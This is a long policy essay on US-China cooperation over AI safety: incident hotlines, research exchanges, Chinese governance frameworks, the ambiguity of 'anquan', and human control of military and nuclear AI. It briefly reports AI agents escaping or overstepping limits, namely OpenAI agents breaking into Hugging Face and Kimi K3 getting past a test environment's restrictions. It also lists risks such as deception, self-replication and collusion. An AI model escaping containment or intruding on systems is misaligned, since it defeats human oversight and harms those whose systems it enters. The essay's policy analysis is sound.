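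These problems affect Chan's hotline least, because officials could use it before they knew who was responsible. CISS warns that governments may increasingly mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A call could help whether the cause was a terrorist or an escaped AI agent, although a government that had ordered the attack could still lie about it.

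## The case for preparing, working in parallel or not sharing

Those who would begin with the threat from terrorists and criminals want Washington and Beijing to start exchanging something soon. Others are more cautious. Some would prepare for cooperation without assuming it will happen, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment would have each country do most of the work at home. The most cautious position is to share nothing, because a rival might misuse whatever it receives.

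### Preparing first

Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), a page on a public voting site, summarises a RAND paper on planning for cooperation. The RAND author assumes that keeping open the option of working with China later serves American interests, and he proposes ways to do so. A sceptic can accept this fairly easily without trusting China today. She only has to think that a future president might want to cooperate at short notice, perhaps after a serious accident, and that the government would not then have time to build what it needed.

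Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives some support to the worry about time. It argues that an endorsement from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can test models, define thresholds, balance economic and security interests, and authorise the next step. It treats distrust as the basic problem, but argues that divided bureaucracies explain why even leaders who want to cooperate may achieve little. The United States has an added difficulty because the people who run its agencies can change every four years.

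Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese company's servers and begins to disrupt American ports, and Beijing offers to compare ways of containing it. Washington would need an agency able to test those methods, and it would have to decide which results count as dangerous. The departments responsible for trade and defence would have to agree on what to tell the Chinese, and an official would need the authority to send it. The US government could arrange all of this without talking to China, and most of it would be useful even if China never offered to cooperate.

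Someone also has to decide when to put the plan into effect. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the US and Chinese governments to define in advance a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would lead them to take steps to pace its development. The US government could write such a definition privately, but the Chinese government might then not see the urgency of an event that the US considered an emergency. A joint definition avoids this problem but requires talks, which a government that only prepares is putting off.

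Waiting is also risky. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, warns that people may remember the September 2026 summit as "a fatal blunder" because the two governments and the AI industry chose ceremony over action. RAND's earlier *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) says that neither country could manage the misuse of human-level AI alone, and that progress "will not emerge organically" but needs deliberate diplomacy. Preparing at home is therefore a good first step, but it is a poor substitute for contact because neither country can find out alone whether the other will answer a call or understand the question.

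### Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel"

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) opposes waiting but expects little from agreements. He thinks binding commitments "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now, but that each government will reduce the risks of AI if it believes its own security requires this, "regardless of what the other does". He therefore expects the most important decisions to be domestic.

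Sheehan says more about what each country already does than about what it should do next. The United States has the longer history of technical research on frontier safety. China has spent four years building a system in which developers must register and test their models, and experts from companies, universities and government write technical standards. Regulators first used this system to control information online and have since extended it to labels for AI-generated content, strict rules for companion chatbots and early safeguards for agents. Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from how the system works, especially as he sees no sign that it dramatically slowed Chinese innovation. He doesn't want them to copy it, though, and much of it conflicts with free speech and with limits on state power over companies.

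The two countries would share only limited information. Officials would warn each other of new threats and compare good ways to detect and reduce dangerous capabilities. Track II meetings would handle less sensitive subjects. Sheehan accepts that working out how to test for a capability can come close to working out how to build it. If a technical exchange looked too risky, the participants could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

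Sheehan also offers a rule of thumb for safety techniques that make models more capable. If a technique makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it. The figures are only illustrative, and nobody can yet measure safety in this way. They also don't show who gains. If American developers already have a trick that gives them the same 2 per cent, sharing the technique narrows their lead. The rule still holds if an accident in China would harm Americans badly enough, so anyone applying it has to judge how far the harm from accidents would spread and how much a small lead is worth.

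The exchanges are also meant to let each side see what the other is doing. Without any information, leaders will assume that their rival has abandoned safety to win, and they may cut corners themselves. If Chinese officials say that they take a risk "very seriously", the Americans can ask how they test for it, and the answers will often show whether anyone has thought hard about the problem. Sheehan calls this confidence in the other side's understanding, as opposed to its intentions. The distinction is sensible, but as Sheehan concedes, a government can understand a danger and still run the risk.

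This arrangement should survive a political crisis better than a joint project would, although Sheehan does not say so outright. If Beijing withdrew from an exchange of methods after a dispute over Taiwan, both countries would keep their own testers and whatever those testers had learned, while withdrawal from a shared testing laboratory would stop the testing there. The exchange would still be about as fragile as any other talks, and if it ended during a crisis, the two governments would lose sight of each other's precautions just when each was most likely to assume the worst.

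The most debatable premise is that self-interest will produce enough safety work. If safety is a public good, each country has a reason to leave the work to others. Sheehan admits that his approach "might well prove insufficient" and treats a binding agreement as a bonus.

### The case for sharing nothing

Senior members of the Trump administration have rejected closer arrangements than Sheehan's. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States opposed "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent ruled out a pause in AI development, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Neither statement rules out sharing safety research, but someone who distrusts China on governance or a pause has reasons to distrust it on research too.

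#### Help to a rival's military

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) supplies the technical part of the argument, although its purpose is to find safe ways to engage. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could also help to train a model to carry them out. Such a test typically consists of tasks and a way to score them. A developer can let a model attempt the tasks many times and adjust its parameters to favour whatever scored well, which trains the model to hack.

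Interpretability research has carried over in a different way. RAND notes that discoveries about the inner workings of models have in a few cases inspired changes to models' basic components. The resulting systems are more efficient but no safer. Efficiency matters most to developers short of computing power, and American export controls have put Chinese developers in that position. Sharing such work could therefore undo part of the controls' intended effect.

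To justify sharing nothing, an opponent needs three further premises. The research must offer China something it could not soon discover or read elsewhere. That gain must be likely to reach the Chinese armed forces. And a lead of perhaps a few months must be worth protecting even if Chinese models are less safe as a result.

The China Focus essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), by the recent graduate Yaqi Li, disputes the last of these premises. Li argues that neither country can hold a lasting monopoly, because the Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading Western models at a fraction of the cost in January 2025. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because even a temporary lead could matter in a war, or give the leader time to make a dangerous system safe before anyone else builds one.

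A better reply is to choose what to share. RAND considers non-technical subjects less risky, and Sheehan's fallback is to discuss general approaches without sharing the actual test questions. The argument about military help is strong against handing over a cyber test with its scoring system, but it doesn't support a ban on all sharing, because it applies only weakly to work such as comparing definitions of an AI incident. People still disagree about how much a few months' lead is worth, and their estimates depend on how fast they expect AI to improve.

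#### Theft and dishonest partners

Joint work may also leak secrets or let a partner plant a backdoor, as Bucknall and colleagues warn. The argument for sharing nothing is based on the assumptions that contact gives China access it would not otherwise have, and that Chinese researchers would pass on what they learned to the state.

The second assumption has some support. The China AI Development and Safety Research Network, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025, includes two agencies with direct government ties. According to China Focus, Western researchers who work with its members can't always tell whether a co-author is giving her own view or the state's. But a state that wants to steal a model's weights can hack the company that owns them whether or not scientists are meeting. Sharing a computing cluster might give the state access to the company's computers, but publishing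 a method or talking about risk does not.

Li responds to the worry about giving away information by asking Congress to treat unofficial research exchanges as "intelligence, not concession". The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is the main way American researchers learn how Chinese thinking about AI is changing. Li's argument works only if the Americans learn at least as much as they reveal, which is hard to establish because the Chinese participants are learning too.

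#### Talks that slow one side down

An American opponent of cooperation may also fear that Beijing would offer promises about safety in exchange for better chips, and that long negotiations would give officials in Washington a reason to delay new export controls. Chinese officials may likewise fear that Americans will use talk of safety to hold back Chinese companies.

MacCarthy and Schonander reply that the talks should not be a negotiation "where one side gives something up", so neither side would have a concession to trade. Sheehan would refuse such trades even when they look attractive. He argues that making advanced AI safe takes sustained effort on a changing problem, and that a government that agreed to it reluctantly, to please another country, would do it badly. He thinks the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials want to discuss only chips.

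These rules can keep chips off a meeting's agenda, but they can't stop either government from cancelling the meeting in protest at a new export control. Opponents and supporters of talks disagree about whether officials would still keep chips out of the talks when a trade deal was within reach.

#### Promises that nobody keeps

Besides its point about China's character, Bessent's remark contains a broader argument that restraint is foolish because the other side will keep going. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state.

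An example shows how the two views differ. Suppose these numbers measure how good each outcome is for the United States, and that China's position is the same in reverse.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 3 | 2 |

Here racing alone is worth less than a safe draw, because the winner has to live with a system that it may not control. If the Americans think China will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* to them on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. They should hold back if *p* is above two-thirds. In this case Bessent's objection is about information, and anything that gives Washington good reason to be more confident that China will hold back moves it closer to holding back too.

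If the 3 is changed to a 5, winning the race alone becomes the best outcome. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* however sure the Americans are. Both sides race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 4. To avoid this, the two governments would need penalties for cheating, or a long enough relationship for each to punish the other later. Better information would not help. The dispute is therefore about whether a country that won the race could safely control what it had built, which is partly a technical question about alignment.

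None of this counts directly against sharing safety research, because a country can use a good method even if its rival promises nothing. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, similarly suggests treating the dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 as voluntary steps to build confidence, without enforcement or verification. She quotes Bessent in favour of more transparency, so an official can rule out a pause and still want to know more about what China is doing. The Center for American Progress answers him with modest proposals, including an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns and a working group in which each side would explain how it uses testing. A sceptic can fairly reply that voluntary steps are easy to take and abandon, so they reveal little about what a government will do under pressure.

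### Research exchange without an official agreement

Li mainly argues that researchers can cooperate when governments can't. Research exchange needs no treaty, public budget or political sponsor. Private foundations pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which has continued through a pandemic, a trade war, a crisis over Taiwan and two changes of American president. In March 2026, staff of the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare how the two countries regulate frontier AI, while the governments were coordinating almost nothing. China Focus contrasts this with cooperation on climate change, which depended on support from presidents and their envoys and shrank sharply when it lost that support in Trump's first term.

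The comparison is persuasive about meetings, but most of what survived was discussion, joint statements and a glossary of terms. None of Li's examples involves American and Chinese teams running sensitive experiments together on frontier models. The record therefore supports the kind of exchange Sheehan wants but offers little evidence about joint research on dangerous capabilities. Private money also protects researchers only while their governments allow them to meet. Li asks Congress to ensure that American research funding doesn't depend on avoiding Chinese partners, which shows that politics could still affect this work.

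Its independence also limits its influence. The people who attend these dialogues and those who brief Congress on AI strategy mostly move in separate professional circles. Li considers the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary more precise than any the American government has produced, yet there is no channel for bringing its definitions into the work of NIST, the American standards agency. The essay proposes official go-betweens to link the dialogues to NIST and to TC260, its Chinese counterpart. They would give the research more influence, but also give both governments more reason to control who takes part and what participants say.

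## Chinese proposals for cooperation on AI safety

TC260, the standards committee that Li wants to connect with the unofficial dialogues, writes a guide to AI risks under the supervision of China's internet regulator. It released the third version in September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Such official Chinese texts cover most of the dangers in the American lists, but also include requests that American authors seldom mention, such as help for poorer countries and an end to restrictions on technology. Scholars at Chinese institutes ask for less, in more specific terms.

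### State documents

In October 2023, Xi announced the first of these texts, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Within a week, China had sent it to the UN Secretary-General with a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*. In the initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals. It also calls for tests based on a system's risk, AI that people can explain and trace, and continued human control. The ministry justifies these proposals by saying that governing AI is a task for every country.

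The ministry devotes more space to its conditions than to research. It says every country should have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system, and suppliers should respect the sovereignty and laws of their customers' countries. It objects to "exclusive groups" that hold others back and to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains, presumably meaning American export controls above all. It also wants AI technology released as open source. It makes no exception for dangerous capabilities, whereas much of the American proposals is about deciding what to withhold.

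The foreign ministry also published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which was released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Only the tenth of its thirteen points is mainly about safety. Under that point, countries would test systems for risk, share information about threats, prepare for emergencies, and spend more on research into interpretability and safety. The twelfth point, on helping developing countries, contains the most concrete offer of joint work. Leading AI countries would set up joint laboratories and "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", presumably so that one country could accept another's test results. The fifth point calls for an open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources" without explaining what is sensitive, and this is the closest the plan comes to limiting what countries share.

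Concordia AI noted that the plan came from the conference, not directly from the central government, and that nobody had publicly named an agency to carry it out. Central government departments did issue a plan at the next conference, in July 2026. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), the 2026 plan covers eight areas, including data, computing power and open source. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a Chinese engineering research centre, lists cooperation on safety governance seventh.

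The same digest reports a signing ceremony for the agreement that sets up the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organisation a year earlier, when Concordia AI found the details too vague to judge. Its three goals at that stage were to deepen cooperation on innovation, to close the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, and to coordinate governance. Only the third has much to do with safety, and none includes joint testing or research on dangerous capabilities. Members could choose to add such work, but the founders seem to have had mostly economic development in mind.

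TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is guidance, not law. It is mainly for Chinese organisations that build or use AI, although 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), on the state news agency's website, presents the series as a way of carrying out the 2023 initiative. In a state television interview in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compares the framework to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company.

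One of the framework's five principles and one of its sections cover international cooperation and consensus-building, respectively, but foreign readers will probably find it more useful as an official account of what could go wrong. The preface states that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that people need to watch whether it will develop faster than they can foresee or control. It also predicts that AI will make cyberattacks more automated and extend their effects into the physical world.

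An appendix covers AI agents. According to the South Korean article *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (OhmyNews), its main requirements are that each agent have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, that a person approve its high-risk actions, and that its operator cancel its credentials when it is retired. Bengio and colleagues found similar requirements in the guidance of several countries, so managing agents should be an easy subject for countries to exchange information on.

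### State-linked institutes and scholars

Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is a university think tank that also does commissioned research for the foreign ministry and other ministries. In June 2026, a month after Trump and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI, it published a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, added a longer list in September in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the views that several other Chinese scholars, including Cai Cuihong at Fudan University, published around the time of the May summit.

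| Author | Areas | Reason | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao, CISS | Testing methods, incident reports, misuse in cyber and biology, child protection, jobs | Risks cross borders, and a government may mistake a malfunction for an attack | No new sanctions just before talks, safe places for researchers to meet |
| Sun, CISS | Risk classification, loss of control, interpretability, misuse by terrorists, jobs, AI for climate and health | No country can deal with these risks alone | A role for other countries and the UN |
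| Dong, CISS | Deepfakes and other disinformation | A false video can set off a crisis before anyone has checked it | Neither side has to give up its position in existing disputes |
| Cai, Fudan | Incident reports, testing methods, red-teaming, cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control | Each side's search for an advantage may make both less secure | Reciprocity, a limited agenda, a place for developing countries |

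Xiao sorts her proposals by the three types of risk in the International AI Safety Report. Under misuse by non-state actors, she suggests that the two governments identify types of critical infrastructure to protect and consider voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. Since criminal gangs will not sign such a list, it would be a promise by the two governments about their own hackers. This proposal is more ambitious than Chan's under the same heading, and much harder to agree on.

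She wants a joint technical working group on malfunctions that meets regularly to compare testing methods, incident reports and ways of releasing models responsibly. She thinks systemic risks, such as the effects of AI on children and employment, may be the easiest subject because they are the least politically sensitive. Choosing them makes sense if the purpose is to show goodwill, but a successful exchange about child safety would teach neither side much about containing an AI agent.

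Xiao proposes starting crisis communication with named contact points in the relevant agencies and building something more formal later. She argues that both governments have the authority to act in an emergency but that much of the knowledge is in companies and universities. A Chinese official who receives a warning about an unfamiliar type of model failure may therefore need to find an engineer before answering.

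Her political conditions are modest. She asks the two governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a meeting, and to stop treating every advance in AI as part of a contest. She also wants researchers to be able to meet online or in third countries without putting their future travel or employers at risk. She criticizes China as well as the United States, because China has called for substantive technical talks without publishing a clear agenda, leaving the Americans to propose most of the subjects.

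Cai's condition of reciprocity is stricter. According to Concordia AI, she writes that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk assessments or rules that the United States defines alone. China might therefore refuse a finished test for biological risk from an American agency, even if the test was excellent. Bucknall and colleagues make a similar point about verification tools.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, published an essay on the first day of the May summit. According to Concordia AI's summary, the essay focuses more on why China and the United States should lead than on particular research projects. It warns that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social emergencies, and cites Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of how quickly AI is advancing.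 It argues that only these two countries have the resources and influence to bring others into an effective system of governance.

This fits awkwardly with the official preference for a process open to everyone. Sun tries to reconcile the two positions by proposing that China and the United States work on methods of classifying risks that many other countries could accept, and that they take shared projects to the UN. He denies that this would amount to a "G2", in which two powers settle matters for the rest. Smaller countries may see little difference if China and the United States have already agreed on the important points.

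### Concordia AI

Concordia AI, based in Beijing and Singapore, is the most independent of these authors, although it often works with state-backed institutions. In 2025, it and Shanghai AI Lab wrote a framework to help developers manage severe risks from general-purpose models. The framework includes red lines and early-warning signs for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI, deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems.

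These subjects are much closer to those in the IDAIS statements and the Singapore texts than to those in the action plans. An American laboratory could compare its own thresholds with those in the framework even if diplomats have not yet defined "AI safety", although the framework was not an offer to a rival. Shanghai AI Lab also based its tests of 18 models on the framework, so there are results to discuss as well as principles.

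During the same conference, Concordia AI held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with CISS, the Carnegie Endowment, research groups at Oxford and others. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, says in Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently. This is probably true of the experts Tse meets, but the official Chinese lists show that it is less obviously true of the governments.

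### What American lists seldom contain

The official texts treat access to AI as part of governing it safely. China wants poorer countries to receive computing power, training and data, and to have an equal say in the rules. Some of this could improve safety, because a country that can't test models can't tell whether a cheap imported one is dangerous. But a data centre in a poor country does not make AI safer by itself, and the action plans don't distinguish aid that would improve safety from aid that would only spread the technology.

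In the CISS collection, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University offers a reason for the emphasis on access. He writes that the United States tries to advance the best models, while China tries to spread AI through the whole economy, with the state coordinating data, computing power and uses. A government that thinks of AI as infrastructure will naturally worry about who has access to it. His account flatters China a little, but it helps explain why so many Chinese proposals seem to treat AI like roads or power grids.

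Open-source models serve the same aim of access, and Chinese authors also defend them on safety grounds. One example came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Xiao writes that an open Chinese model from Z.ai helped to contain the incident. The Reuters account in Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports only that Hugging Face used the model to analyse the intrusion, after more restricted American models had proved less useful.

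The same article gives a counterexample. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the restrictions of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so Moonshot cannot recall it. The 2025 action plan proposes technical safety guidelines for open-source communities, which could be a useful starting point for American and Chinese developers, but it does not propose a way to decide when a model is too dangerous to release.

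American authors mostly want small meetings of specialists from the US and China, whereas the Chinese government wants the UN to play the main role. The foreign ministry's spokesman explains in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) that no country or company can find effective solutions on its own. The UN gives a voice to countries that will face the risks but have no frontier laboratory. However, it is poorly suited to confidential discussions of how to test for cyberattack skills. Chinese scholars appear to recognise this, since nearly all of their technical proposals are for the two countries alone. The government's preference for the UN also did not stop it from agreeing to a bilateral dialogue in May 2026.

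Objections to export controls vary more by author. The foreign ministry opposes coercive measures in general, while Xiao asks only that Washington not impose new ones just before a meeting. Washington could meet her request without lifting any controls. Sheehan and the other Americans who want to keep chips out of safety talks could probably accept it too, because it affects only the timing of new controls.

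Xiao and Cai both complain that Americans treat too much of AI as a security matter. Cai warns that security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of skilled people. Her list seems to cover what Chinese researchers have lost, or fear losing, in dealings with the United States. But Chinese policy has a similar problem at home, partly because of the language.

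### One word for "safety" and "security"

English-speaking specialists usually use "AI safety" to mean preventing harm from accidents and from systems that behave badly, and "security" to mean protection against hostile people. Chinese has one word for both, *anquan* (安全), which is also used in the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity.

TC260 uses the word *anquan* three times in the first sentence of its principles. The committee commits to "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" *anquan*, gives development and *anquan* equal weight, and promises to prevent the *anquan* risks of AI. The first phrase is a diplomatic doctrine about relations between states. The foreign ministry's English version of the 2023 initiative has nearly the same first two phrases and translates *anquan* as "security" in both. For the risks of AI, the English half of the framework uses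 "safety". English readers therefore see two separate subjects, which Chinese readers can see as one.

OhmyNews reports that the risks in the framework include illegal information that threatens the state's ideological *anquan* (safety or security) and "cognitive warfare", or attempts to influence how a population thinks. Officials recommend technical measures that include content identification and safety testing, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), on the website of China's national radio. An American who proposes joint work on "AI safety evaluation" probably means tests for dangerous capabilities, but the Chinese translation can also cover tests of whether a model produces forbidden political opinions.

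Suppose China and the United States set up a mutual recognition platform of the kind in the 2025 action plan. An American model might pass every test for help with weapons but fail the Chinese assessment because it criticises the Communist Party. A Chinese model might be certified mostly because it refuses to discuss such subjects. If each government had agreed to accept the other's "safety assessment", China would have to accept the American model as safe, and the United States would have to accept the Chinese one. They could avoid this by agreeing to recognise results on named tests, such as whether a model helps a novice grow a particular type of virus, and leaving the word "safety" out of the agreement.

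Chips are another example. OhmyNews reports that item 2.1.4(c) of the framework counts supply cuts caused by other countries' export controls as a risk. The item falls under the heading that the English contents page translates as "Inherent safety risks of AI". On this definition, the Chinese officials who wanted to talk about chips in Geneva in 2024 were raising a safety issue. MacCarthy and Schonander's rule that safety talks should exclude export controls looks neutral in English, but a Chinese official may see it as removing one of the risks from the agenda.

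In her essay on disinformation, Dong proposes that the Chinese and American governments take a few hours to consult before reacting to a suspicious video, and that each be able to read the other's labels on AI-generated media. Both ideas resemble American proposals. She also wants each country to publish more official records in a form AI models can easily read, so that they have credible sources on disputes such as Taiwan. Dong presents this as a defence against models learning from unreliable material, and it may be one, but an American official could just as easily see it as a plan to get government positions into chatbots' answers.

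Translators sometimes avoid choosing between "safety" and "security" by using both. The English title that Concordia AI gives for Chinese companies' July 2025 commitments includes "Security and Safety", while the Chinese title that the technology site IT之家 printed uses *anquan* once. Americans do not always distinguish the two consistently either. Xiao points out that the Trump administration's order and memorandum of June 2026 place AI safety within national security, next to military uses and critical infrastructure. However, those documents do not cover ideological conformity, where a loose translation is most likely to cause trouble.

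### Influence over the rules, or real concern?

Xiao reports that some people in Washington see the World AI Cooperation Organization as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips and AI. The other official proposals can easily be read the same way. Xi launched the first of them before an audience that China has long courted with loans and railways, the new organisation will be in Shanghai, and safety is one item among many in both action plans. According to OhmyNews, the framework's criteria for trustworthy AI include a right not to be forced to take sides, a familiar request in Chinese diplomacy but an unusual criterion for software.

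Chinese writers are open about wanting international influence. Li Yangchun, whose research academy helped write the framework, told state media that China's approach offers a practical model for governing AI safety worldwide. Americans who promote their own testing standards abroad hope for much the same influence, so wanting it doesn't show that the concern about safety is insincere.

Rules that China imposes on its own developers are better evidence than speeches, because they cost Chinese companies money and do little for China's reputation abroad. According to Prothom Alo, the first version of TC260's framework, in 2024, already included the possibility that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The second version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. Outlook India reports that in May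 2026 three Chinese government bodies required developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. Officials have also begun to draft a compulsory safety standard for agents, which Tse says would be the first in the world.

Some officials also discuss weaknesses that a publicity campaign would leave out. Wang Zhiwei of the internet regulator's technical centre told state media that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of models' safeguards. He was speaking at the launch of a framework meant to show that China has AI risks under control, and the backdoors he mentioned would affect the open-source software that China recommends to other countries. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI, warned at the 2025 Shanghai conference that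 AI that controls its own training could go beyond human control.

These rules can have more than one purpose. A government that wants to control what people read will also want to control what AI agents do, whether or not it fears they will escape. Some Chinese concern is also more about American power than about AI. Prothom Alo reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model as serious risks to China's infrastructure. Chen's fear is reasonable, but it gives him a reason to strengthen Chinese defences and no particular reason to exchange test methods with Americans.

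The sceptics' strongest evidence concerns disclosure. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, writes that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests. Rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but, as in the United States, not to the public. Z.ai took down its public list of software flaws that one of its models had identified and said that future findings would appear through state databases.

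Xiao and Cai both propose that the two countries exchange incident reports. But a Chinese company could not warn an American one directly, because its report would first go to officials in Beijing, who might pass it on, shorten it or withhold it. There is fairly strong evidence of real technical concern in China, but only weak evidence that Beijing would share what it learns from its own failures. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 could provide stronger evidence if Beijing used it to report a Chinese model failure that Americans did not already know about.

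## Military AI and nuclear command and control

Many lists of AI safety topics leave out military AI, even though a warning from Beijing about a failing AI system would be most urgent if the system belonged to the Chinese armed forces. The technical scope of the Singapore editions excludes rules for weapons and nuclear command, and Siddiqui and colleagues left out the most sensitive subjects. In *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, Xiao and Zhu think consensus may be easier to reach on the governance of AI in society than on military security. They still consider it extremely important to keep military AI from upsetting strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power has a reason to strike first.

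Diplomats and security scholars often begin with this subject. Unlike most writers of AI research agendas, they have decades of arms control to draw on. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue started with AI-enabled weapons in October 2019, and its first three rounds covered off-limits targets and the data such weapons use, according to the South China Morning Post. In ChinaTalk's poll, nuclear risk was one of only two topics that the former officials scored well for feasibility.

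### The statement of November 2024

When Biden and Xi met in Lima, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that the official Chinese summary made the same point about nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never said this before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

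China has long resisted talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than the American one. The Pentagon estimated at the time that China had 500 operational warheads, while the United States had 1,770 deployed. A promise about human control was probably easier for Beijing to accept because it doesn't affect those numbers.

The promise leaves much undefined. It doesn't mention AI, which appears only in the sentences around it, and neither leader explained what counts as "control". It also covers only the last step, "the decision to use". Before a president decides, satellites and radars have to detect a launch, software has to identify it, and officers have to present the options. AI could do most of this work without breaking the promise. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi argues that the hard part is managing AI at many points in large systems of people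 and machines, and that control of the button is only one of those points. In the same collection, Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic, and wants the two countries to break these systems into separate steps and look for the risks in each.

Even at the last step, human control may be weaker than it sounds. In his reply to Sisson, Sun warns that in many systems with a nominal human check, the person has little real chance to intervene. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risk, cites an estimate that a US president would have "at most twelve minutes" to decide how to respond to an attack. If the president spent that time reading a machine-written summary of a warning that a machine had also produced, their control over the decision would be very limited.

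#### Later statements

The leaders' statements in 2026 were broader and vaguer. In September, Xi said at the White House that AI development should always be under human control. Trump had already posted that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

They met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Bessent said afterwards that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional forces. But "involved" is weaker than "control", since even a technician who switches a system on is involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control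 of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. The Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said that Xi asked for AI to remain under human control, but its account did not mention the military.

Sun had suggested in June that China and the United States encourage Russia, Britain and France to adopt the nuclear principle too. The Shenzhen trip was an opportunity to do so, because Putin joined Trump and Xi there to sign a declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) contains a promise of dialogue on nuclear risks but nothing about AI or human control. China and the United States had also declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility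 Declaration*.

### What the unofficial dialogues propose

Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases. The crisis begins with a technical failure or a government's decision to use AI in a dangerous way. A military system then acts, the action does harm, and the harmed state responds, possibly using its own AI systems, which can also fail.

Sisson wants the two countries to agree on how to rank the dangers before they decide which to govern. The usual method is to multiply an event's probability by its seriousness, but there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of these crises. The countries could instead count the ways each type of system might cause a crisis, or start with the systems closest to deployment. Sun prefers to start with those systems while watching the others, since an immature technology may suddenly come into use.

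Other members of the dialogue have more specific suggestions. Colin Kahl, a former American under-secretary of defence, offers the longest list.

| Subject | Proposal | Author |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | A common list of failure types, and definitions of intentional and accidental "disruption" and "destruction" | Kahl |
| Limits on use | A person must authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters, such as when one side's jets intercept the other's | Kahl |
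| Limits on targets | Neither side uses AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command and communications | Kahl |
| Testing | Exchange of testing principles and documents on process, but not code | Kahl |
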